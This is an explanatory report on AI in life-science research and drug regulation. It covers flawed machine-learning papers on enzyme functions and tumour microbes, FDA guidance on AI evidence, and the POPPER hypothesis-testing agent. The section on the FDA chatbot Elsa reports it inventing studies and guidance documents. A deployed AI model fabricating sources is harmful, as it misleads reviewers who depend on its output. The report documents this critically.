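Peer reviewers also missed serious errors in two papers far more ambitious than the formulaic health-survey studies. A 2023 paper in Nature Communications used a machine-learning model to predict what hundreds of poorly understood bacterial enzymes do, and a 2020 paper in Nature used machine learning to identify cancers from traces of microbial DNA. Both models had scored very well on standard tests. Outside specialists found the errors, but the first public correction took eight months in one case and more than three years in the other. Both papers predate today's research agents, but these agents still depend on public databases like the ones the papers used.

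### How the enzyme model worked

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists classify them with EC numbers, four-part codes that start with the general type of reaction and get more specific with each part. Even in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, biologists don't know the precise function of about a quarter of the proteins.

In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 22 million enzymes from the public database UniProt. Their program, DeepECtransformer, takes an enzyme's amino acid sequence, scores 2,802 possible EC numbers, and assigns any that pass a threshold. If none does, it searches for a similar enzyme that already has a label. The team split the data at random, using 80% for training,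 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. On about two million test enzymes, about 97% of the program's labels matched the database.

The 97% score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on unknown proteins. A random split can put closely related enzymes in both the training and test data. Most UniProt labels are also predictions, made by comparing sequences, so the test mostly measured agreement with other software. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, cite estimates that at most 15%, and perhaps less than 0.5%, of the proteins in UniProt are linked to experimental data.

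Kim and colleagues then ran the program on 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions had little experimental support. It assigned EC numbers to 464 of them. For laboratory tests, the team randomly picked three of the 179 that were likely to dissolve well, one from each of three enzyme classes. They purified each protein, mixed it with the chemicals it was supposed to act on, and measured the product after 20 to 30 minutes. All three showed the predicted activity.

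Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The team also used the program to label 128 million proteins from 70,600 genomes.

### What a check of 453 predictions found

The program had given YciO, one of the three tested proteins, the same function as another *E. coli* protein, TsaC, which carries out an early step in modifying the RNA that cells use to build proteins. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes how Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, knew the claim was wrong from experiments she had done more than a decade earlier. She and her colleagues then checked 453 of the program's predictions individually against databases and published papers.

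| What the check found | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Same label repeated implausibly often | 126 | 28% |

Only 37% of the predictions were clearly correct, and only three of them added anything to the database.

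Many of the predictions that UniProt already contained resulted from data leakage, which occurs when a model has access to information about the answers that it would not have in real use. UniProt listed the same EC number that the model predicted for 121 of the proteins, and 87% of those labels were already in the version that supplied the training data. Kim and colleagues had started from a list of proteins without enough experimental evidence, but many of those proteins already had a label.

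The repeated labels have a different cause. The model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, although none of them resembles one and experiments have shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to labels common in its training data when a sequence gives it too little information to distinguish between functions. They found that most, but not all, of the repeats were errors, so the number of wrong predictions may be slightly below 245.

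Some of the contradicted predictions were biologically impossible. The program labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It assigned another protein, YrhB, the same function as QueD. Bacteria with a broken *queD* gene still have YrhB but can't perform that function at all, so it can't be YrhB's function.

Finding these errors required very different amounts of expertise. A short program could have looked up the 121 known labels and counted the repeats within minutes. A microbiologist with a database of *E. coli*'s chemistry could have caught the mycothiol error. Distinguishing proteins that look alike but do different jobs required specialists, and even they could not decide 42 cases. If each prediction took half an hour to check, all 453 would take about 227 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work.

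### Why a successful laboratory test wasn't enough

Researchers made this mistake even though YciO had passed a laboratory test. Kim and colleagues compared its activity with published figures for the equivalent enzyme in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and found that YciO was more active. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found it was about 20,000 times slower.

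According to Thomas, experiments in living cells had already shown that *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC, even if it makes extra YciO. The two proteins probably share an ancestor, and YciO may have kept a trace of its ancestor's activity without using it. YciO's function is still unknown, although the genes near it suggest that it helps process a different type of RNA.

Kim and colleagues had also examined which parts of YciO's sequence the network relied on. These matched a known pattern for enzymes like TsaC, which seemed to support the network's answer. But YciO and TsaC have largely the same active site, where the reaction takes place, and one feature that distinguishes them is a positively charged patch elsewhere on YciO's surface. A plausible explanation of how a model reached its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

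The prediction for YgfF, one of the other two tested proteins, withstood scrutiny. The prediction for YjdM remains uncertain because in most bacteria the protein's gene is not near others involved in the same chemistry. All three measurements may well be accurate, but they show what the proteins can do in a test tube, which a quick assay can establish. Most readers take an EC number in a database to mean what a protein does in the cell, and finding that out usually requires altering genes in living bacteria.

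### Identifying cancers by their microbes

The second case had more direct consequences for medicine. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched for microbial DNA and RNA in samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequenced tumours, normal tissue and blood. They reported distinctive mixtures of microbes in most major types of cancer and suggested that a blood test for cancer might be possible. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate.

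Some microbes do cause cancer, including human papillomavirus in the cervix and *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, but it was surprising that nearly every cancer seemed to have its own microbes. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023) became suspicious because the models relied on microbes known only from plants or from places such as the deep sea. One of their laboratories had developed Kraken, the software that Poore and colleagues used to identify microbes. They downloaded the published counts and more than 1,200 of the original samples, and found two problems.

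### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Nearly all the DNA fragments sequenced from a tumour sample are human, so Poore and colleagues started with those that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome. They compared these with a database of nearly 60,000 microbial genomes and counted the matches.

The earlier software had missed many human fragments, an average of 1.4 million per bladder cancer sample. The microbial database did not include the human genome, but some of its unfinished bacterial genomes were contaminated with human DNA. The leftover human fragments matched that DNA, so the software counted them as bacteria.

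The original count for one bladder tumour was 327,985 fragments of *Streptococcus*, but Gihawi and colleagues found only one fragment. To test their explanation, they compared the tumour's leftover fragments with a database made only of *Streptococcus* genomes and got more than 1.4 million matches, of which 98% also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, the count fell to 10,792. Across the bladder samples, the average *Streptococcus* count fell from 560,000 to 36.

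False counts alone don't explain why the models could tell cancers apart. The models could do this if the counts varied with how each laboratory handled its samples and different laboratories handled different cancers. Researchers try to make samples from different laboratories comparable by adjusting the counts, a step called normalisation, but according to Gihawi and colleagues, it made the problem worse.

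### How an absent microbe can identify a cancer

Suppose researchers look for a virus in four tumours and find none. They then use faulty normalisation software that adjusts each cancer type separately:

| Tumour | Cancer type | Virus fragments found | Value after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adrenal | 0 | 3.08 |
| 2 | adrenal | 0 | 3.08 |
| 3 | lung | 0 | 3.15 |
| 4 | lung | 0 | 3.15 |

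The rule "below 3.10 means adrenal cancer" is now right every time, although the virus is absent. Holding back some tumours for testing wouldn't reveal the problem if the software had normalised them along with the others. The rule would fail with a new patient, because nobody could make the right adjustment without already knowing the type of cancer.

The real data contained a similar pattern. *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp, was found in only one of 17,625 samples. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature in one model for recognising this cancer.

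Gihawi and colleagues then selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every original count was zero, and trained models on the normalised values alone. The typical model still detected 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new model did at least as well as the published one. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalisation had added information about cancer type to the data, but they could not say exactly where the process had gone wrong.

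### The authors' defence and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the original paper. They said the normalisation software never had access to the cancer types. When they compared raw and normalised data from one sequencing centre at a time, the models did about equally well on both. They estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in the original databases contained human DNA. They also repeated the work with cleaner data and newer methods, some of which did not exist in 2020, and still found differences between cancers.

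The last point is the most persuasive, though it supports a new analysis more than the published one. The others are weaker. One percent of nearly 60,000 genomes is about 600, and those could produce many false matches when each sample contains more than a million human fragments. The raw counts were also badly inflated, so a model's success with them doesn't show that it was detecting microbes.

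Two of the paper's co-authors later made a better argument about normalisation. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, used a standard formula that processes each sample separately and never uses the cancer type:

value = ln(amount of the microbe ÷ geometric mean of all the amounts in the sample)

Zero has no logarithm, so researchers replace zeros with a tiny number such as 0.000001. An absent microbe then gets a value of −9.8 if the sample's geometric mean, a type of average, is 0.018, but −6.8 if the mean is 0.0009. The absent microbe's value therefore depends on the rest of the sample, and can legitimately help distinguish two groups whose other microbes differ.

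Austin and Korem applied this formula to four examples from Gihawi and colleagues and saw the same kind of pattern in three, including the shrimp virus. In *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025), Salzberg, a senior member of Gihawi's team, called the argument a straw man and stood by all the original findings. Austin and Korem seem to be right that the test with all-zero counts doesn't prove that the cancer types leaked into the data. But they did not rule out a leak, and they left the human DNA out of their analysis. If most of the other counts in a sample are really human DNA, a value that summarises them is weak evidence about microbes.

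Nature retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), experts had reviewed the criticisms and the responses, and some of the conclusions no longer had support. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the work, later said the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true.

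### How long the corrections took

| Step | Enzyme functions | Tumour microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | November 2023 | March 2020 |
| Preprint of the correction | July 2024, after 8 months | July 2023, after 40 months |
| Correction in a journal | July 2025, after 20 months | October 2023, after 43 months |
| Retraction | none reported | June 2024, after 51 months |

The checks took only part of this time. Steven Salzberg told Retraction Watch that his team found huge mistakes "almost right away" after downloading the cancer data. By then, more than three years had passed and hundreds of other researchers had cited the paper. Reviewers could have asked in 2020 why the model's best sign of adrenal cancer was a shrimp virus, but they would have had to look through long lists of model features to notice it.

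In the enzyme case, much of the delay came after the check. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) reports that De Crécy-Lagard contacted the original authors and Nature Communications, and that her team's paper was rejected multiple times. It eventually appeared in a different journal, G3, so readers of the original could easily miss it. Thomas blames a system that offers little funding or recognition for finding errors.

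The enzyme predictions also drew far more attention than the correction. Thomas found that by June 2025 the original paper had about 22,000 views and an online attention score in the top 5% of all research, while the preprint of the correction had only a small fraction of its views and citations. The cancer correction was much more visible. The New York Times (2023) covered the dispute less than four weeks after the preprint came out. Even so, the original cancer paper had 610 citations by the time Nature retracted it.

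### What other researchers built on the results

More than a dozen studies had reused the cancer data by October 2023, according to Gihawi and colleagues. One proposed a set of microbes for predicting breast cancer survival, including one that lives in hot deep-sea vents. Another reported different microbes in the breast tumours of Asian, Black and white women. Researchers who start from someone else's table of counts can do every later step correctly and still get a meaningless result.

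Corrections to these studies have been slow and incomplete. In 2025, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew their 2022 paper on predicting cancer survival and drug response (*Retraction Note*), after reanalysing their data and failing to reproduce the results. A paper on adrenal cancer received an *EXPRESSION OF CONCERN* (2024), which warns readers while the authors redo their analysis. Others have moved on to the same group's later work. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (2026) uses that group's data on fungi in tumours and notes that the group believes it has dealt with the criticisms.

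The result also attracted investors. Knight co-founded Micronoma in 2019 to develop cancer tests based on microbes. By August 2023 it had raised $17.5 million and received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which is meant to speed up development, according to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*. A test based on false signals could have harmed patients if it had reached clinics, although a clinical trial should have exposed the problem first.

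*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* gives researchers better microbe counts for 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. The new counts are often more than 1,000 times lower than the old ones. Researchers still don't know whether most tumours have distinctive microbes. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review from September 2026, warns that contamination can overwhelm the tiny amounts of microbial DNA in tumours and blood, though it is less of a problem in stool, where microbes are abundant.

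Less is known about how far the enzyme errors have spread. *A Data-Driven Approach to Enhance the Prediction of Bacteria–Metabolite Interactions*, a January 2025 study of gut bacteria, ran its own test of DeepECtransformer and found that it got all four parts of the EC number right 67% of the time. The researchers considered this good enough and used the tool's labels to predict which substances the bacteria consume or produce. At that rate, about a third of the labels would have been wrong.

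Wrong labels can also enter databases and then the training data of later models. If a new model learns a false label from UniProt and predicts it for a similar protein, the two entries appear to support each other, although both come from the same mistake. This problem is older than transformers. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite research showing that in some protein families, up to 80% of members are labelled with the wrong function, and that such errors have increased over time. Nobody appears to have traced how many of DeepECtransformer's 128 million predictions ended up in other databases. Retracting the paper would not change labels that people have already downloaded.

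## How drug regulators check AI evidence, and how they use AI themselves

Outside scientists exposed the errors in the tumour-microbe paper by downloading the data behind it. FDA reviewers usually have such data from the start. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must submit its laboratory and animal results, patient-by-patient records from its trials, and details of how it makes the drug. Reviewers examine this evidence the same way whether a chemist or an AI system came up with the molecule. But companies increasingly use AI to produce some of the evidence, and since June 2025 the reviewers have had their own AI assistant, Elsa.

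### Have applications or review times changed?

Most AI-generated hypotheses never reach a regulator. When one leads to a drug, the developer asks the FDA for permission to start human trials and, years later, to sell the drug. Faster discovery affects that final review only by changing the number of applications and the quality of their evidence. With the usual pass rates in later phases, the higher Phase 1 success rate of recent AI-enabled programmes would raise the number of applications from about 14 to about 18 per 100 drugs that enter human trials.

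No such increase is visible yet. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026) counts 67 approvals of new drugs and related products in 2025, compared with 69 in 2024. These figures count approvals rather than applications, and most of the drugs entered trials long before today's AI systems, so the flat total is weak evidence about AI either way. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports a rapid increase in submissions with AI components, with more than 500 received from 2016 to 2023. But that count includes any use of AI in developing a drug, such as analysing trial data, and excludes its use in discovery.

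Review times are also hard to interpret because officials have compared times that weren't measured the same way. The FDA takes up to 60 days after a submission to decide whether to accept it for review, a step called filing. Officials usually count from filing, which leaves out this period and makes reviews look shorter.

| Review | Days from filing | Days from submission |
|---|---|---|
| Average new drug application, 2025 | about 310 | about 366 |
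| Zongertinib for lung cancer, original approval, 2025 | not given | 235 |
| Zongertinib, wider group of patients, 2026 | 44 | 104 |
| Tec-Dara, a new combination of two approved cancer drugs, 2026 | 55 | 90 |
| Orforglipron, a weight-loss pill, 2026 | 50 | 71 |
| Gleevec, for leukaemia, 2001 | not given | 72 |
| Crixivan, for HIV, 1996 | not given | 42 |

The three fast reviews from 2026 went through a voucher programme that the FDA announced in the same month as Elsa. Companies in the programme send much of their material before they formally submit, so some of the reviewing happens before the official review period begins. The drugs were also relatively easy to judge, since two were already on the market in some form and the third belongs to a well-studied class. AI tools may have helped, but the FDA approved some drugs just as fast decades ago. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation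 at Harvard, told FactCheck.org that there was no evidence of a major change yet.

The biggest past improvement in review times came from hiring. In 1992, Congress began charging companies a fee for each application, and the FDA used the money to hire more reviewers. The median review had taken more than two years, and over the next two decades it took a little over one year. The median later fell below ten months, then rose to more than 11 months in 2022–2024, before Elsa existed.

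If every review took 71 days instead of 366, patients would get each new drug about ten months earlier. Clinical development takes around ten years, so this would shorten the combined time for trials and review by only about 7%.

### Seven steps for evidence that comes from AI

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. For example, a company might use a model to predict how the body will process a drug, so that it can run fewer animal studies. The guidance has seven steps, and the FDA illustrates the first three with two imaginary drugs.

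Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but some turned out to be at low risk of it. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify these people in advance so that they can go home.

In step 1, the company states the question it wants to answer. For Drug A, the question is which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay. In step 2, the company defines the context of use, which is exactly what the model will do and what other evidence, if any, will help answer the question. Drug A's model predicts each participant's risk from laboratory values and facts recorded before treatment, and that prediction alone determines who goes home.

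In step 3, the company assesses the model's risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Drug A's model has high influence because the decision is based only on its output. A wrong decision could also have serious consequences, because someone might have the reaction at home, far from treatment. The model's risk is therefore high. The model for Drug B, an injectable drug sold in vials, has a lower risk rating.

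| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right amount? |
| What the model does | Predicts each person's risk | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures a sample from each batch |
| Model's influence | High | Low |
| Consequences of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

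In step 4, the company plans how to show that the model is good enough for this use. The higher the risk, the stricter the standards and the more detail the FDA may want about the model, its training data and where the labels came from. The test data should be independent of the training data, for instance from a different trial. DeepECtransformer's 97% score came from a random split, which would have been hard to defend under this rule. If people will work with the model, the company should test them together.

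The FDA also wants a confidence interval for every performance figure, and the Drug A example shows why. Suppose the test data include 20 people who had the reaction, and the model flags all 20. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate still extends down to 83%, so it might miss one case in six. To show that the model misses no more than 5% of cases, it would have to flag 72 out of 72. If 2% of participants have the reaction, the company would need data on about 3,600 people to find 72 cases, nearly six times the size of an average Phase 3 trial. The model makes its predictions almost instantly, but the company still needs patient data to show that they are safe to use.

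The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results, including any departures from the plan, in step 6. In step 7, the company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can test it more rigorously, add data, change the modelling approach, add safeguards, or restrict or abandon its use. The company can also use other evidence so that less depends on the model. For Drug A, a doctor could examine every low-risk participant before they leave.

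This framework is sensible mainly because it ties the amount of checking to the harm a mistake could do. But the risk rating is a judgement, and companies have an incentive to rate their own models as low-risk. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the rating and the testing plan with it before they run the tests, which would expose disagreements early, but this discussion is voluntary. The framework also suits a model with fixed inputs and outputs better than a research agent that chooses its own analyses, because a company can't easily describe an agent's exact role in advance.

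### What the advice leaves out

The FDA explicitly excludes drug discovery. This is reasonable because laboratory experiments and trials test the molecule however the company found it. If Insilico applies to sell rentosertib, reviewers will judge the drug by its effect on patients' lungs rather than by how the software ranked its target.

The advice also excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient, for example by drafting the application, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This exclusion is more debatable, because a wrong number in an AI-written summary can mislead a reviewer who doesn't look up the original table, even though it doesn't change the trial's results.

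The FDA's drug centre still listed the document as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December, 23 months after the draft was published. Even a final version would not be binding, since companies could use other methods that satisfy the law. The agency is planning further guidance on AI software in manufacturing and clinical studies, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice in July that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year, which she called very slow for AI.

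### Europe's position and the shared principles

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar approach. In a reflection paper adopted in 2024, it treats AI in drug discovery as a low regulatory risk because poor performance mainly hurts the developer. But if the results become part of the evidence for approval, the EMA expects the company to follow the principles for other non-clinical work. In decisive late-stage trials, it does not accept AI models that keep learning during the trial.

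In January 2026, the two agencies published ten principles for using AI to generate evidence at every stage of a drug's life (FDA, 2026). They include matching the amount of checking to the risk, defining the context of use, documenting data, and monitoring models over time. The principles are broad and set no thresholds for passing. Their main benefit is that a company can plan one set of tests with both agencies in mind, although each agency still decides on the drug separately.

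### Elsa and the studies that didn't exist

Elsa is a chatbot for FDA employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors. When the FDA launched it on 2 June 2025, the agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose sites to inspect. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described a reviewer who took six minutes to finish a task that used to take two or three days. How much time this saves depends on how long the reviewer then needs to check the output.

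Two days after Elsa's launch, Al-Faruque reported that some FDA staff found it accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers. In July, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Three said that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that employees also tested it with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain type the FDA had approved for children, and it confidently gave wrong answers. Some still found it useful for meeting notes and summaries.

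NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* gives a similar account from its own interviews. It describes a reviewer who had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to companies because the tool made up FDA guidance documents. The made-up documents were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for them.

The government's replies were inconsistent. A spokesman said CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa. He did not answer Gizmodo's questions about what was wrong in the report. Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns, but acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. A health department spokesperson told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore added safeguards and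 training.

Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, had given the most useful reply a month earlier. He first said that Elsa couldn't hallucinate, then explained that he meant only when staff use it with a document library that it has to cite. Without a library, he told RAPS (*FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, 2025), it could make things up like any other model. This probably explains why some employees had much better experiences than others.

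Even the narrower claim goes too far, because requiring citations from a fixed library largely prevents references to imaginary studies, but a model can still cite a real document for something that isn't in it. In BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, Stanford researcher James Zou warned that models can hallucinate even when they summarise documents.

A handful of anonymous complaints can't show how often Elsa was wrong. About 6,000 employees were using it each week by late June 2025, so even a low error rate would have produced many errors. The complaints also predate improvements to the underlying models and to the way Elsa finds documents.

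### Elsa since 2025

In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can analyse numerical data, draw charts, search a secure copy of web content and run custom agents. The agency also merged more than 40 sources of application data into one system and began connecting it to Elsa. In 2025, reviewers had to upload documents themselves, and one told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files. Direct access makes Elsa much more useful for reviews, but it also increases the consequences of its mistakes.

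FDA officials said in May that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they did not rule out its doing so later, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI to speed up approvals. His figure does not measure the results of that use, and FactCheck.org found that he had overstated other claims about approvals.

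The only measured gain Hogan Lovells mentions is in public records requests, which the FDA says it now handles about 85% more efficiently. Much of that work is finding and blacking out text, so the gain is a poor guide to how well Elsa helps someone judge a drug. The agency does not appear to have published Elsa's error rate or its effect on review times.

Staffing changes make any effect harder to detect. In 2025, the agency laid off employees and lost experienced reviewers. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer have also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI is still a top priority, but Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now leads the work across the agency. The future of the voucher programme is also uncertain. Makary made many of his changes outside the formal process, and Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026)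 says this makes them easier to reverse. If average review times fall next year, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was Elsa, the vouchers or an easier mix of drugs. If they rise, the loss of experienced staff could be hiding a benefit from AI.

### Is faster AI-assisted review worth the risk?

There is a good case for using AI in drug reviews. An application can run to 500,000 pages, according to Particle.news' *FDA Introduces Elsa AI to Fast-Track Drug and Device Approvals*. Reading it all at a minute a page would take one person about five years, working full-time. Reviewers work in teams and already have to choose what to read closely, so software that searches the rest could find problems they would otherwise miss. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that AI could take over tedious tasks and give reviewers more time to look for signs of fabricated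 data.

The danger is greatest when the company and the reviewer rely on similar models. Suppose, using invented rates, that a company's AI-written safety summaries omit a sign of liver damage in 10 of 100 applications. An independent reviewer who misses 10% of such omissions would overlook one. A reviewer relying on a model with similar blind spots, which misses 80% of them, would overlook eight. Shared models are a realistic concern because in 2025 Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude, which drug companies can also buy.

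Reviewers can reduce this risk by using AI on the trial records instead of the company's text. If Elsa writes code that counts liver injuries from the patient data, an omission in the company's summary won't affect the count, and a statistician can inspect and rerun the code. Asking Elsa to summarise the company's summary is quicker, but the result will leave out whatever the company left out.

The FDA's main safeguard is human review, and it says that experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. If they do this thoroughly, they lose much of the time Elsa saves, because they have to read the original to be sure that a summary has left out nothing important. According to Futurism, one employee complained in 2025 that watching for Elsa's mistakes took extra time. If staff check only what looks suspicious, they will miss omissions when the summary still seems plausible.

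The FDA's own seven steps would be a good way to assess Elsa. If a reviewer uses Elsa to decide which reports of side effects to read, a mistake could have serious consequences. Elsa's influence is low if the reviewer reads every report anyway, and high if the reviewer reads only the ones it flags. By the agency's standards, a high-risk use calls for independent test data, error rates with confidence intervals, and a test of the model and its users together. The FDA would probably ask a company for more than a general assurance of human review for such a model.

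The agency could run such a test without involving any patients. It has a large archive of completed reviews, including reviews of drugs whose dangers became clear only later. It could plant a few errors in some old applications and compare how well reviewers do with and without Elsa. The outcomes of those applications would have to be absent from the model's training data, and the reviewers would have to be new to them. The test would probably take months, about as long as one ordinary drug review.

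## Software that checks findings: falsification tests, AI reviewers and automated reproduction

FDA reviewers use Elsa mainly to read and summarise evidence that companies have already produced. Other software tests a finding on data that its authors may not have used, or judges whether the finding is plausible. This software works about as fast as the systems that generate hypotheses, so it could in principle keep up. A well-documented example is POPPER, a system of AI agents that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*.

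### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER starts with a hypothesis in ordinary language, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. No database contains a direct answer, so one agent derives a consequence that data could contradict, and a second agent writes and runs the code to test it.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which here is that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. If that is true, ZAP70's activity should not rise and fall with the activity of other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. If the data show that it does, the original hypothesis gains support. This is closer to ordinary statistical testing than to Karl Popper's own advice, which was to try to refute the theory one hopes is true. POPPER therefore never shows a hypothesis to be wrong, and either collects enough evidence in its favour or runs out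 of tests.

The design agent receives the names of the tables and columns but not the data, so it can't choose a test based on the result. It criticises and revises its own proposal. A relevance checker, also a language model, then scores how strongly the null hypothesis implies the proposed consequence and discards proposals with low scores. The second agent analyses the data and reports a p-value. For the biological tests, the agents had 22 tables with about 85 million records on gene activity, genetic variants and protein interactions.

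### Evidence that can be multiplied

POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The figures that Huang and colleagues publish fit this formula:

e = 0.5 ÷ √p

If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05, the e-values are 5, 2.5 and 2.24, and their product is about 28. POPPER would accept the hypothesis, because a 5% error rate requires a product of at least 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. The threshold works because a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

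In the slides *POPPER*, Jin (2025) notes that the product can be read as a gambler's wealth. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, whenever they decide to stop. POPPER can therefore run one test at a time and stop once it has enough evidence. A researcher who kept running tests until an ordinary p-value fell below 0.05 would eventually "confirm" almost any hypothesis.

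The table follows the ZAP70 example. Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate in their experiments, so the threshold was 10.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity correlate with pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that alter its activity also alter the pathway in immune cells? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
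| Do people with rare variants of it have unusual immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | about 31 |

The third test produced no p-value. The published total makes sense only if POPPER treated the missing p-value as 1, which halves the evidence.

This flexibility makes each result count for less. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, isn't valid for POPPER's tests because they aren't independent and their number isn't fixed in advance. It would turn 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 into a combined p-value of 0.0014, which looks far stronger than a product of 28.

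### When the error rate holds

The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if each consequence follows from the null hypothesis, each p-value is valid given what the agents already know, and the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. According to Jin, the p-value condition means that the agents never reuse data and never look at a dataset before deciding to use it.

The first assumption is often false in biology. Many genes are active mainly in immune cells, so their activity rises and falls together across tissues even if none of them regulates the others. ZAP70 could therefore pass the second test in the table without having any effect on interleukin-2. Nusrat and Nusrat's comparisons with random genes showed the same weakness in some of Kosmos's claims.

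Huang and colleagues also assume that the agents' training was independent of the data. That is doubtful for public databases, because language models were trained on many papers based on them. An agent may therefore have learned in training that a gene stands out in a table it has never opened.

POPPER's formula can't correct an invalid p-value, and valid ones can be hard to get. Jin considers language models good at producing them, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents make subtle errors even on well-defined statistical problems, where the main task is to pick a suitable test.

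### Error rates, power and nine human scientists

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns in the data so that no real links remained, and counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. To measure power, they used the original data and 20 hypotheses that a large laboratory gene screen had supported. They did this for two immune signals, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

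| Method | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma | Power, interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8.2% | 58.0% | 8.5% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 34.0% | 89.7% | 30.0% | 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 26.4% | 80.0% | 17.3% | 65.0% |
| A general-purpose AI agent | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

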